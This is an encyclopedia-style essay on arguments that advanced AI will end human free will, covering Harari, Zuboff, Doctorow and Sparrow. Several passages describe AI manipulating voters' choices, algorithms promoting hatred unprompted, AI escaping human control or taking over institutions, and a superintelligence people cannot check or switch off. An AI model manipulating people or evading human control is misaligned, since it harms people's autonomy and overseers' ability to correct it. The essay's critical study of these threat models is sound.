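# Claims that advanced AI will destroy human free will, and the charge of hubris

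## What is claimed, and what "free will" means in the claim

Some writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence will end human free will. They say people will still make choices, or seem to, but the choices will no longer be their own in the way that now makes them responsible for what they do. Critics reply that these writers overestimate machines and underestimate people. The dispute involves both the old philosophical question of whether anyone has free will at all and the unsettled question of what AI will be able to do.

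An AI could be involved in a voter's choice between two candidates, Adams and Baker, in several ways. It might predict her vote a week ahead from what she reads and buys. It might lead her to choose Baker by selecting the stories and arguments that reach her. She might ask it whom to vote for and follow its recommendation. Or it might have the power to alter her ballot, or even her decision, but never use that power because she happens to pick the candidate it was instructed to favour. In every case she goes into the booth and marks a ballot. Whether she has lost her free will in any of them depends on what free will is, and philosophers have never agreed on that.

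### Free will, determinism, autonomy, superintelligence

Free will is the control over our choices that makes them our own and makes us responsible for them. The link to responsibility is standard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, defines free will as the kind of control people need to be responsible for their actions. If someone seized a voter's hand and dragged it across the ballot, nobody would blame her for the vote, because she had no control over it.

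The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the two usual accounts of the control that free will involves. One is the ability to do otherwise. For example, a voter who chose Adams could have chosen Baker. The other is being the source of the choice, which means the vote came from her and not from something working through her. Many philosophers think free will requires both.

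A thought experiment by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, based on a type of case Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969, separates being able to decide otherwise from deciding through one's own thinking. A neurosurgeon called Black secretly puts a device in the brain of a patient, Jones, which lets a computer monitor how Jones is inclined to vote. If Jones shows any sign of choosing Bush, the computer will make him decide for Clinton. Jones decides for Clinton on his own, so the computer never intervenes. He could not have decided otherwise, yet Fischer holds him responsible because he reached the decision through his own thinking. Philosophers still dispute that judgment. The case closely resembles that of an AI that could overrule a voter but never does.

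Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. If it is true, the state of the world long before the voter's birth already allowed only one ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that people often confuse determinism with predictability and with fate, the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If an AI predicted every vote correctly, that would not by itself mean that the past had fixed the votes. An AI also could not make determinism true, because determinism is a thesis about the whole universe and was true or false long before anyone built a computer.

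Autonomy is governing one's own life by values and reasons one accepts on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act on her desires, whereas autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. Accounts of autonomy usually require competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that a person can examine her desires and endorse them. She can meet these conditions in one part of life and fail them in another, as when an addicted smoker runs the rest of her life well but cannot control her smoking.

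Writers on AI often treat autonomy and free will as nearly the same thing. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes that people have "free will and autonomy" and calls autonomy intrinsically tied to free will. But the difference can matter. A voter who has let an AI pick her candidate at every election for twenty years may have very little political autonomy left, but may still be able to refuse its advice tomorrow.

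A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every intellectual domain. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, and *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) also adopts that definition. Some people use the term only for an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

### What each view of free will would count as a loss

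In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 59% of the 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will (PhilPeople, *Free will*).

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if every choice has sufficient prior causes. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, thought a person has free will if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. Most later compatibilists ask for more, because people can meet that condition while hallucinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives this example. Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the process behind the choice be able to respond to reasons. On their account, the voter would lose free will if an AI had changed her so that she would back Baker whatever she learned about him, even about bribes.

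Libertarianism (unrelated here to the political doctrine) is the view that free will exists and requires choices that prior causes do not fix. For most libertarians, the voter chooses freely only if she could have chosen differently with everything up to that moment exactly the same. She would lose her free will if an AI fixed her choice before she made it. Thomas Reid wrote in 1788 that if another being causes a person's decision, directly or through instruments, the decision is "the act and deed of that being".

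Free-will scepticism is the view that people do not have free will, with or without AI. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, finds the argument against ultimate moral responsibility very strong, and adds that the experience of choosing convinces many people that they are responsible, and that no argument changes this. For a sceptic, an AI cannot destroy the voter's free will, because she never had any, though it could still take other things from her. Spinoza denied free will but thought that people could be more or less self-determining, depending on how far a true understanding of the world governs their emotions. A sceptic who agrees with him could regret an AI filling the voter with false fears, because they would make her less self-determining.

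### The common form of the argument

Philosophers who think determinism rules out free will often argue in a very short form. Acting of one's own free will requires that one could have done otherwise; if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise; so if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will. The arguments about AI have much the same build, with a machine in the place of determinism:

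1. AI will have a certain power over people.
2. Someone, or the AI itself, will use that power, or else the power will simply exist.
3. That power, used or merely held, removes something that free will needs.
4. So people will lose their free will.

The first line, the power premise, is each argument's assumption about how much an AI could do to people or for them. It is a forecast about technology, so evidence about machines bears on it. The third line is a philosophical claim that no benchmark result will settle, because a compatibilist and a libertarian could agree on every fact about what an AI did to the voter and still disagree about whether she chose freely.

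"AI will destroy free will" covers three different claims, and each of them fills in these lines differently.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known advocate of the claim that AI will manipulate, or "hack", people's choices. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of giving her reasons. AI could make it possible to know a voter well enough to predict and push her. If somebody used that ability, she would no longer be the source of her vote. The AI would not need to be superintelligent, only good enough at reading and influencing people.

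Sparrow claims that people will live under the power of a superior AI, and that its kindness would not help. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines in control might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. The argument is about domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. Domination requires far more power than manipulation does, because people must be unable to check or overthrow the AI. Sparrow uses the word "freedom" in a political sense that depends on people's standing towards one another, so the argument needs a further step to show a loss of free will.

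Another claim is that people will stop making their own decisions. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and chooses better than people do. People come to let it decide what they eat, whom they date and whom they vote for, because their own choices turn out worse, and over time they lose the skill of deciding. The AI doesn't need to deceive or threaten anyone. Its power comes from making better decisions across most of life, and from institutions that come to prefer its judgment to people's. Krook also assumes that no reward can adequately compensate people for the autonomy they give up.

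Experts disagree about every version of the power premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect the AI to escape control, and humanity then to die out or permanently lose power. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do without overturning the existing order.

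The voter's position differs in each of these futures. If the dominance doctrine is right, her superior is the person or government that owns the machine. Under the extinction doctrine, the AI itself could hold the power that Sparrow fears, though without the kindness. The replacement future has no such ruler, but Amadori and colleagues list mass manipulation among its dangers. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can therefore still worry about what an AI does to her vote.

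### One person's freedom and a society's

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the word "autonomy" first described self-governing city-states in ancient Greece, and people did not widely apply it to individuals until the European Enlightenment. Both senses are still in use, and the public debate about AI often shifts between them.

AI could undermine a society's power to govern itself without undermining a voter's free will, or the reverse. Suppose that a country has given an AI the last word on everything its government used to decide. The voter studies the candidates, Adams and Baker, weighs them using her own judgment and votes for Adams as freely as before. Her vote changes nothing, because the office no longer has any power. She has kept her free will, but her society has lost its power to govern itself. Now suppose instead that parliament and the courts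 work as before, but an AI has manipulated this voter in particular. Her society still governs itself, but her own choice has been compromised.

Much of the recent alarm concerns society as a whole. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that some people in San Francisco's AI circles regard a "handover" as one of the better outcomes. A handover means deliberately giving an AI final authority over humanity's direction. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. This objection concerns collective self-government, and it would apply even if the AI never interfered with anyone's private decisions.

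Other authors move between the two levels without saying so, although accepting a claim at one level does not commit a reader to the claim at the other. Sparrow warns of an AI with power to interfere in "humanity's choices", and illustrates the danger with employees whose bosses can make trouble for them on a whim. Krook starts with a person who lets an assistant choose dinner and ends with an AI that would "place the entire human race under a conservatorship", the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot.

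### The hubris charge

The hubris charge is the criticism that claims about AI ending free will rest on technologists' overconfidence in their machines and in their theories of people. One part of the charge disputes the power premise. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions; IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* quotes the remark in order to answer it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) questions both the imminence of superintelligence and the benefits its promoters expect. Another part concerns the people who make the predictions. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe from it. A third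 part concerns the public. On this view, anyone who thinks a machine can manipulate voters at will has too low an opinion of voters. Some of those who raise the alarm accept part of the criticism. Teslo takes the AI builders' forecasts seriously but grants that closeness to a technology is a poor guide to its effects on society. Sparrow acknowledges that many computer scientists find the discussion of superintelligence silly, and argues only from the assumption that they are mistaken.

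## The argument that AI can "hack" human choices

Harari published the best-known version of the manipulation argument in the *Guardian* in September 2018. The word "hack" comes from computing, where a hacker studies a system until she can make it do things its owner never intended. Harari thinks people can be hacked in the same way, because their choices have causes, and an outsider who learns enough about those causes can start supplying some of them.

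### The 2018 argument

The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes long passages of the article, mostly to disagree with them, on his blog Why Evolution Is True, in *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018). Applied to the voter choosing between Adams and Baker, the argument goes like this:

1. The voter's choice has biological and social causes. Her genes, biochemistry, family background and national culture all help to determine it, and she did not pick her genes or her family.
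2. Someone with a good understanding of biology and a lot of computing power could use data about her to build a model of how she works. The Inquisition and the KGB lacked both.
3. The model need not be perfect. It only has to know her a little better than she knows herself.
4. Whoever owns the model can then see which fears and cravings she already has, and use them as levers.
5. So the owner can predict what she will want and can also change it, or "reengineer" her feelings, as Harari puts it.

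Harari's argument requires only that an AI know people better than they know themselves. The AI doesn't have to read minds, and Harari grants that perfect knowledge of a person is impossible. But most people don't know themselves very well. A voter may sincerely believe that she votes on economic policy when for twenty years she has voted for whichever candidate frightened her less. Someone with her voting record and reading history could notice that without a theory of consciousness. The voter can make the standard harder to meet by getting to know herself better. Harari says in an interview with Nautilus, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, that this is partly why he meditates for two hours a day.

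Many people have an old friend or a sister who can predict their choices better than they can, and nobody thinks this abolishes their free will. The danger therefore has to come from what the model's owner does with the predictions, and here the argument needs a much stronger claim, that the owner can change people's choices as well as predict them. The ability to predict something doesn't include the ability to change it, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but can do nothing about it.

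Harari gives the example of two neighbours. One is biased against immigrants, so hackers show that person a fake story about a gang of immigrants who rape local women. The other favours immigration and thinks its opponents are fascists, so the hackers show that person a fake story about right-wing fanatics who murder immigrants. Each believes the story because it fits what they already think. Harari told Nautilus that Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook profiles, hacked people in this way. But the hackers in his example intensify fears that both people already had, without giving either a new desire.

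Coyne complains that Harari never makes clear how the engineering of feelings would happen, and doubts that it is a danger even for this century. That is a fair objection to the last step, but it doesn't rule out the weaker conclusion that a campaign can choose which of the voter's existing fears is on her mind when she votes. If she fears both crime and corruption, a campaign that knows this can fill her last week before the election with messages about crime and keep corruption out of sight.

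### What Harari thinks people would lose

In the same Nautilus interview, Harari calls free will a myth. He argues that natural processes are either deterministic or random, and that neither kind amounts to freedom. People make choices, he says, but they don't choose the desires behind them. It therefore seems odd for him to warn people about losing control of their choices.

The warning makes more sense as a warning about authority. Harari says that liberal societies give individual choices final authority, on the view that the voter knows best and the customer is always right. A vote can have that authority even though it has causes, as long as they don't include someone who wanted that result and arranged it. If Baker's campaign can produce the desire to vote for Baker, a vote for Baker reflects the campaign's wishes and loses that authority.

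This repair works, but it means Harari can't also hold that all caused choices are equally unfree. He calls desires unfree because people don't choose them. By that test, a national culture and a propaganda firm do the same thing to the voter, since each gives her desires she didn't choose. To treat the firm as an intruder and the culture as part of her, he has to say that some causes leave a choice more her own than others do, as compatibilists have said for centuries. Why Evolution Is True points out that Harari has only the libertarian kind of free will in mind and leaves out the compatibilist kind. His warning needs the compatibilist kind, which he can follow Spinoza in calling self-determination, a matter of degree.

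Coyne raises a different objection: liberalism never depended on free will. Even a strict determinist can defend it on its results, because societies that give people wide freedom and equal opportunities turn out better. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the danger. If letting voters decide is good because of its results, a campaign that can steer voters at will spoils those results too.

Harari adds that people who believe in free will are the easiest to manipulate, because they assume nobody can manipulate them. Coyne finds this far-fetched. A reader of the blog replied by quoting the psychologist John Bargh, who thinks people neglect to defend themselves against advertising because they believe they control their own minds. That would explain why believers are careless, but it wouldn't show that disbelievers are any harder to fool.

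### The sensors

Harari also wrote in the 2018 article that hackers then had to rely on outward signs such as purchases and searches, but that biometric sensors could give them direct access to people's inner lives "within a few years". He described to Nautilus a system that would monitor someone's heart, brain and blood pressure and detect that her anger was 6.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, even while she denied being angry.

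Eight years later, millions of people wear watches that record their pulse all day, but a fast pulse can mean anger, fear, coffee or a flight of stairs, and the reading alone doesn't show which. Data from the body does reach companies that want it. The Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019) mentioned breathing machines for people with sleep apnea that secretly sent usage records to health insurers. Those records showed whether patients had used the machine, but not what they felt. Brain recording has come further than most people expected in 2018. In 2025, researchers at Meta and a Basque research centre decoded unspoken sentences from signals recorded outside the skull. But they did this in a laboratory, and a political campaign can't do it to voters in everyday life.

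The forecast was wrong about how people would reveal their inner lives to machines. They did so on a huge scale, but by typing. Someone who tells a chatbot about her marriage and politics gives the chatbot's owner more information than her blood pressure would.

### The argument by October 2026

By then Harari's argument had moved from the body to language. In an April 2023 essay for *The Economist*, he warned that AI could form intimate relationships with people and use the intimacy to change their opinions. He thought arguing back would be pointless, since a bot has no opinions to change and learns from every exchange how to argue better. A reader of the economist Pierre Lemieux's Econlib post about the essay asked how a bot would get him into a conversation, given that he doesn't answer calls from strangers. That was a good question in 2023, but people have since started conversations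 with bots themselves.

The other change is who does the hacking. In 2018 it was governments and corporations using AI. Gardels's later interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, records Harari's view that AI is no longer a tool but an agent, because unlike a printing press it can decide for itself what to produce. Harari's main evidence is social media. Companies told their algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site, and the algorithms found that promoting hatred and fear did this best, though nobody had asked them to promote either.

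Harari also explains there how an AI could gain power without a robot army. He compares it to a corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is more powerful than any lion inside the American legal system, because she knows how to use its rules. AIs inside banks, armies and universities could have the same kind of power. Harari described the AIs of that time as "idiots" outside their narrow fields. That is no longer true of the leading models, but his comparison doesn't depend on AIs being narrow.

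On 5 October 2026, Harari combined these arguments in a conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa before about 900 people in a London chapel. The Nerve published the conversation as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He said that humans conquered the world with language, and that something else now understands and produces it better than they do. He argued that AI will take over everything made of words, so people who want to keep some kind of freedom have to ask what they are beyond words. He favoured using existing AI systems in medicine and transport, but wanted the race to superintelligence to stop.

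This version is more frightening than the 2018 one, but it assumes far more. The earlier argument assumed only a campaign with a decent model of the voter, while this one assumes a machine that surpasses human abilities in general, acts on its own account and escapes human control. A reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away can reject this version but would still need to answer the original argument.

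### Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

When Ressa raised the suggestion that nobody can control the models, Harari answered that there is "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one", in history or in evolution. Chickens don't control humans, and he expects the gap between humans and AI to be at least as wide.

The best counterexamples to the idea that a less intelligent party can't control a more intelligent one come from Harari himself. He told Gardels that people who understand nuclear physics usually take their orders from experts in ideology or theology, as they did in the Soviet Union. If the physicists were cleverer than the commissars, then less clever people controlled cleverer ones for decades. Harari could reply that the commissars were just as intelligent in a different way, since they knew how to keep millions of people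 working together. But then intelligence has many forms, and it is no longer clear which form decides who controls whom. A better reply is that commissars and physicists are both human and the gap between them is small, but the claim then applies only to very wide gaps in intelligence.

Babies are far less intelligent than their parents and still get them up at three in the morning, but they influence their parents without controlling them, and only because evolution made parents care. Parasites are a stronger example. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled organism with no brain, can make an infected rat less afraid of cats, in which the parasite reproduces. Harari could correctly reply that the parasite can do only this one thing, which took natural selection a very long time to produce, and that it can't respond if the rat does something new, but the example still shows that steering a creature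 doesn't always require outthinking it.

Roman history offers evidence both for and against this argument. Harari points out that dozens of emperors fell to powerful subordinates or became their puppets, and he expects an AI to manipulate a paranoid dictator easily. But emperors also kept able generals under control for years at a time with pay, oaths and rival generals, and these methods did not require the emperor to be smarter than the generals.

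The present may be the most awkward case for Harari's argument. In that London conversation, he said that AI already handles language better than people do and that people are still in control. If humans came to control the world through language, then they now control something that surpasses them in the ability he thinks matters most. He would presumably answer that intelligence involves more than skill with language. That is reasonable, but it also gives less reason to think that taking over "everything made of words" would mean taking over everything.

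Even if no counterexample holds up, there are few cases to learn from, and none is quite like AI. Humans design AI, choose what it learns and can test it before release, whereas chickens did none of this with humans. The lack of a precedent for keeping control across such a gap in intelligence is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of proving that control will fail. Losing control of AI also would not automatically mean losing free will, since humans confine chickens with fences and have never needed to change what the chickens want.

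### Zuboff: companies that profit from certainty

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, makes a version of the argument that is about business and doesn't require superintelligence. *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?* (Zuboff, 2019) begins with Google around 2001, when the company was under pressure from investors and had large logs of what people searched for. Google used some of this data to improve its search engine. The rest, which Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, proved good for predicting which advertisements people would click on. Google sold those predictions to advertisers, and between 2001 and 2004 its revenue rose from $86 million to $3.2 billion.

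She argues that competition then pushed companies through several stages. First they collected data on a larger scale. Then they sought more varied data, moving from the screen into cars, homes and bodies, and from what people bought to their voices and moods. Eventually they found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Zuboff calls this last stage "economies of action", and describes companies "tuning", "herding" and conditioning people without their noticing. In the mobile game Pokémon Go, for example, shops and restaurants paid to have players led to their doors.

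In her Harvard Gazette interview, Zuboff says this takes away the "right to the future tense", which she calls the essence of free will. She means a person's ability to project herself into the future and make that future part of her life now. Suppose the voter resolves in spring to read both manifestos before the autumn election. That plan is already part of her life. A company that has sold a prediction of her vote has an interest in what she does before then, and if it interferes, it has begun to shape her future in her place.

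Zuboff explains why anyone would bother to hack an ordinary person, which Harari mostly takes for granted. Her account also fits his social media example better than his own does. The algorithms may have begun promoting hatred without being programmed to, but companies programmed them to hold people's attention because attention makes money.

However, not all of her examples involve manipulation. One is a car that won't start because the driver has missed an insurance payment. That is a real loss of control, but the company has stopped the driver from driving without changing how much she wants to.

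### Doctorow: the evidence comes from salesmen

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights activist, answered Zuboff in 2020 with a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. He shares her alarm about the technology companies but thinks she has mistaken the source of their power. In his summary of the book in Boing Boing (2020), he argues that the problem is monopoly, and denies that big technology companies used data to build a "mind-control ray" to sell people fidget spinners, or that Cambridge Analytica hijacked it to make people racist.

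His main point, which he makes in Pluralistic's *The Persuaders (how minds really change)* (2022), is that the leading evidence for technological brainwashing was always what advertising companies told customers and shareholders about their own products. Critics knew that these companies lied about their data, their taxes and their workers, yet believed them when they boasted that they could convince anyone of anything.

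Some of Zuboff's evidence fits this description closely. She quotes the research director of Gartner, a business advisory firm, who predicted that connected devices would let businesses sell "guaranteed outcomes". She reasons that nobody could offer such a guarantee without the power to bring the outcome about, so that power must be growing. But people often sell guarantees they can't honour. She also quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that the technology could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". He was describing his own work, and the article gives no independent measurement to compare with his claim.

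Doctorow offers simpler explanations for what looks like mind control. One is that advertisers find people instead of changing them. *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags* (Doctorow, 2018) describes Facebook as a tool for finding people with uncommon traits, and on the podcast Big Tech he gave the example of showing cheerleading uniform ads to cheerleaders. Another explanation is dominance. If the only search engine people use lists a false claim first, they will believe it, because the search engine is usually right and they aren't in the habit of checking elsewhere. He also points to lock-in, where customers can't easily leave. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so when the Chinese government wanted privacy apps gone, it could order Apple to remove them.

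He has since made the same reply to claims about AI. In May 2025, in a post that usonian (2025) copied to a forum as *Mark Zuckerberg announces mind-control ray (again)*, Doctorow mocked the Meta chief executive's promise to investors that AI-designed advertising would sell almost anything. He argued that everyone who had claimed to have perfected mind control, from Rasputin to the CIA's MK-ULTRA programme, was lying to others or to themselves. He was still sceptical on 30 September 2026, when, according to *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026), he told a Harvard audience that talk of AI changing the world, for good or ill, may miss the real risks.

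Doctorow is right that a sales pitch is poor evidence and that finding a buyer is different from creating one. But an exaggerated claim can still be partly true. His list of frauds also has the same weakness as Harari's remark about chickens, since both infer from past cases what a new technology will or won't do. Researchers can now measure AI persuasion directly instead of relying on advertisers' claims.

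Doctorow also argues against a stronger claim than Zuboff needs. A technique that moved five percent of people would be nothing like a mind-control ray, but it could still decide an election. He grants that years of repetition can shift opinion a little at a time, and that Goebbels and Mao raised angry mobs without commercial surveillance. This weakens the claim that the danger is new more than the claim that it exists.

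The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), thought that surveillance and monopoly were both to blame. That looks like the better view, and chatbots make it easier to see why. Zuboff is most convincing about the companies' motives. As AI companies prepared to sell advertising, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* blamed the priorities of the companies that own the systems. Doctorow better explains how a company could act on those motives. If the voter asked a chatbot about Baker, and its owner would profit from Baker winning, the chatbot could leave out the story about the bribes. A voter who consulted nothing else wouldn't know it was missing, and the owner wouldn't need a model of her to do this.

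## The argument that even a benevolent superintelligence would leave people unfree

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it never interfered with them, because it could do so whenever it chose. Harari and Zuboff have a different worry, that somebody will use a machine to interfere with people's choices. A critic can answer them by showing that nobody does this or that it doesn't work, but neither reply answers Sparrow's argument.

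### Pettit and the kind master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of republicanism. This is an old tradition of political thought, unrelated to the US Republican Party, in which a free person is someone without a master. A more familiar idea, which Isaiah Berlin discussed in 1958 as negative liberty, is that a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants.

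The case of a kind master shows the difference between the two ideas of freedom. The Roman politician Cicero owned a secretary called Tiro, was fond of him and eventually freed him. Suppose Cicero had never interfered with anything Tiro wanted to do. By the standard of negative liberty, Tiro would have been free even as a slave, but a republican thinks he would have been unfree until Cicero gave up the power to interfere.

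In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit sets three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so arbitrarily;
3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

Someone interferes "arbitrarily" in this sense if the interference depends only on their own will and nothing forces them to consider what the other person wants or thinks. The interference need not be random or cruel. Cicero met all three conditions. He could have sent Tiro to work in the fields, he needed nobody's agreement, and a free man would have decided for himself where to work. Cicero's affection for Tiro made this unlikely but did not take away his power to do it.

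A fond master dominates his slave even if he never interferes with him. A tax office interferes with citizens constantly, yet Pettit doesn't think the laws of a well-run democracy dominate anyone. Such laws don't meet his second condition for domination, because those who set the tax have to serve the interests of the people who pay it, as the payers themselves see those interests, and the payers can hold them to this by contesting the decision. Pettit requires that this happen in public, that people be able to speak for themselves and for their groups, and that the challenge have a real chance of succeeding.

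### From a kind master to a kind machine

Minsky's remark that people might become pets if they were lucky comes from a *Life* magazine article about an early robot. Just before that, he said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance".

Many later writers have concluded that people should try to improve their luck. They work on what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence cares about human beings. Sparrow likes to call it the "how do we ensure that AI does not eat us" problem. He thinks that solving it would leave people in much the same position, because the trouble with being a pet is having to depend on luck at all. His argument runs like this:

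1. A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice, and people could not stop it.
2. Nothing except its own will would make it consider their interests.
3. Whoever has that kind of power over others dominates them, however kindly it treats them.
4. People whom another party dominates are not free.
5. So a superintelligence would leave people unfree even if it were friendly.

Sparrow takes the argument's first step, the power premise, from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most responsible for serious worry about superintelligence. The premise is that such a machine could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Sparrow calls this "an article of faith" in their literature and assumes it without defending it. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether a superintelligence is coming, and in a footnote he wonders why nobody worries about genetically modified,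 superintelligent tapirs, which seem to him no more impossible. He therefore concludes only that people who believe AI research may produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing the research, even if they could make the machine friendly. Whether any machine could have that much power is a separate dispute.

Sparrow also argues that people living under a superintelligence could not pass Pettit's "eyeball test" with it, which asks whether citizens can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. The superintelligence would have security cameras instead of eyes, and it would not be their equal. They would have good reason to pander to it, much as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. Even someone it had always treated well would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

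### Could good intentions make the difference?

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's good, so its interference would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator also interferes only for people's good but is still a dictator, and that power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a better arrangement than a benevolent dictator, in which the AI would find out what people wanted and bring it about, like a civil service that carries out laws others have made. Sparrow grants that "there is something in this". Suppose the machine asks everyone whether to build a new railway, listens to the arguments and follows the majority. People get the railway they voted for, but if the machine stopped asking next year, nobody could make it start again. In a free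 country the government has to listen to reasons, and sometimes it has to lose the argument and give way. The last check on a government, behind elections and courts, is that its citizens could overthrow it. If the power premise is right, they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

A second reply is that engineers could build the AI so that it never wanted to harm people or change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". But he says people would still be at the machine's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to act against them. He has three doubts about such a design. A machine with hardwired limits on its desires might not count as an agent, or as truly intelligent. Nobody may be able to impose such limits on a superintelligence. And a machine with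 fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong.

The doubt about agency weakens his own case. A dam could drown everyone in the town below it, but it doesn't dominate them, because it has no will for them to be subject to. If a hardwired AI isn't an agent, it may be more like the dam than like Cicero. It would be dangerous and people would need to inspect it, but it wouldn't be their master.

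The last doubt is much stronger. A machine might do exactly what its designers thought best in the year they finished it, so nobody would have to fear its whims. But if people came to disagree with it about education or old age, they couldn't change what it does or switch it off. The designers, who might be long dead, would then rule everybody else through it. That would fail Pettit's demand that people be able to contest power, whether or not the machine has a will of its own.

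### Unused power

A defender of negative liberty can say that this argument is really about risk. Slaves of kind masters have plenty to fear, since a master can lose his temper, go bankrupt or leave his slaves to a cruel son. If the chance of interference were zero, it would be hard to name anything the slave could not do. On this view, Sparrow has found a good reason to doubt that a friendly AI would stay friendly. But that is part of the problem Friendly AI researchers are working on, and he calls their work a distraction.

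The republican can point to Tiro's last day as a slave. If Cicero was as kind as the example supposes, freeing Tiro barely changed the chance that Cicero would interfere with him, yet it changed something important that likelihood alone doesn't explain. But what changed may have been Tiro's standing rather than his freedom, since he went from being Cicero's property to being a person whom Cicero had to ask. Someone could agree that being a superintelligence's pet is degrading and still describe the wrong as inequality rather than unfreedom.

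The mere possibility of interference also cannot be enough to make someone unfree. Any five of the voter's neighbours could overpower her if they banded together, so by that standard nobody would ever have been free. Pettit's conditions exclude the neighbours, because they have no joint plan and would have to answer to the police. The conditions would not exclude a superintelligence, which would be a single party, ready to act, with no authority able to hold it to account. The argument therefore survives this objection, but only because its premise about the machine's power is so strong. If people could reliably check a machine much cleverer than they are, it would dominate them no more than the neighbours do.

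### Strong states

The same reasoning condemns governments that people can't contest, which is the result republicans want. It doesn't condemn every government with an army equally, even though no citizen can resist a modern state on her own. Democracies dominate their citizens less, but a minority that loses every vote for fifty years has little real power to contest anything. Pettit says that one party dominates another "to the extent that" it meets the conditions, so domination comes in degrees, and a fairly good democracy can dominate some of its citizens a little.

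Nuclear weapons are a more awkward case for this argument. An American president can order their use without anyone else's consent, and the people of other countries can't vote against it. Hundreds of millions of people therefore already depend on the president's restraint. Anyone who consistently holds the republican view of freedom should say that the president dominates them. Yet most of them choose their jobs, friends and governments much as they otherwise would, which suggests that people can live under a power they can't resist and keep a good deal of freedom. Sparrow could answer that nuclear weapons are useful for very few purposes, whereas a superintelligence could interfere in almost anything.

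The reasoning also applies to states that use AI. Overthrowing a government has usually depended on soldiers and police refusing to shoot. In October 1989, the East German security forces in Leipzig held back from a crowd of some 70,000 protesters, and the regime fell within weeks. A government with an automated army and police would not need people willing to shoot. It might still hold elections, but its citizens would have lost what Sparrow calls the ultimate check, and this could happen well before any machine became superintelligent.

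### Political liberty or free will?

Tiro had free will even before Cicero freed him from slavery. If he had miscopied a letter out of spite, he would have chosen to do it and been responsible for it. Masters have always held slaves responsible for what they do, and would hardly have bothered if slavery took away a slave's power to choose.

Fischer's case of Jones, a voter with a computer monitoring his brain, supports the same conclusion. Fischer holds Jones responsible even though the device would have stopped him from deciding to vote for Bush. A friendly superintelligence need not block any choice. The voter under its power can pick Adams or Baker, and nothing happens to her either way. Even a philosopher who thinks free will requires the ability to do otherwise has no reason to say she has lost her free will, unless the AI has decided in advance which vote it will allow.

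So if the argument works, it shows a loss of political liberty, not of free will. Pandering to the machine could also reduce people's autonomy. Someone who has spent her life guessing what the machine would like may come to want it too without ever having examined why, as subordinates sometimes do with their bosses. But that is a guess about psychology, and it applies only to people who know about the machine and care what it thinks of them.

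### The case for handing over

Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances have to agree to become an AI's pets, but wants them to see this as a threat, not a promise. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read in the AI industry, took a friendlier view in *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that people may have good reason to automate, as they do other services when a machine does them better.

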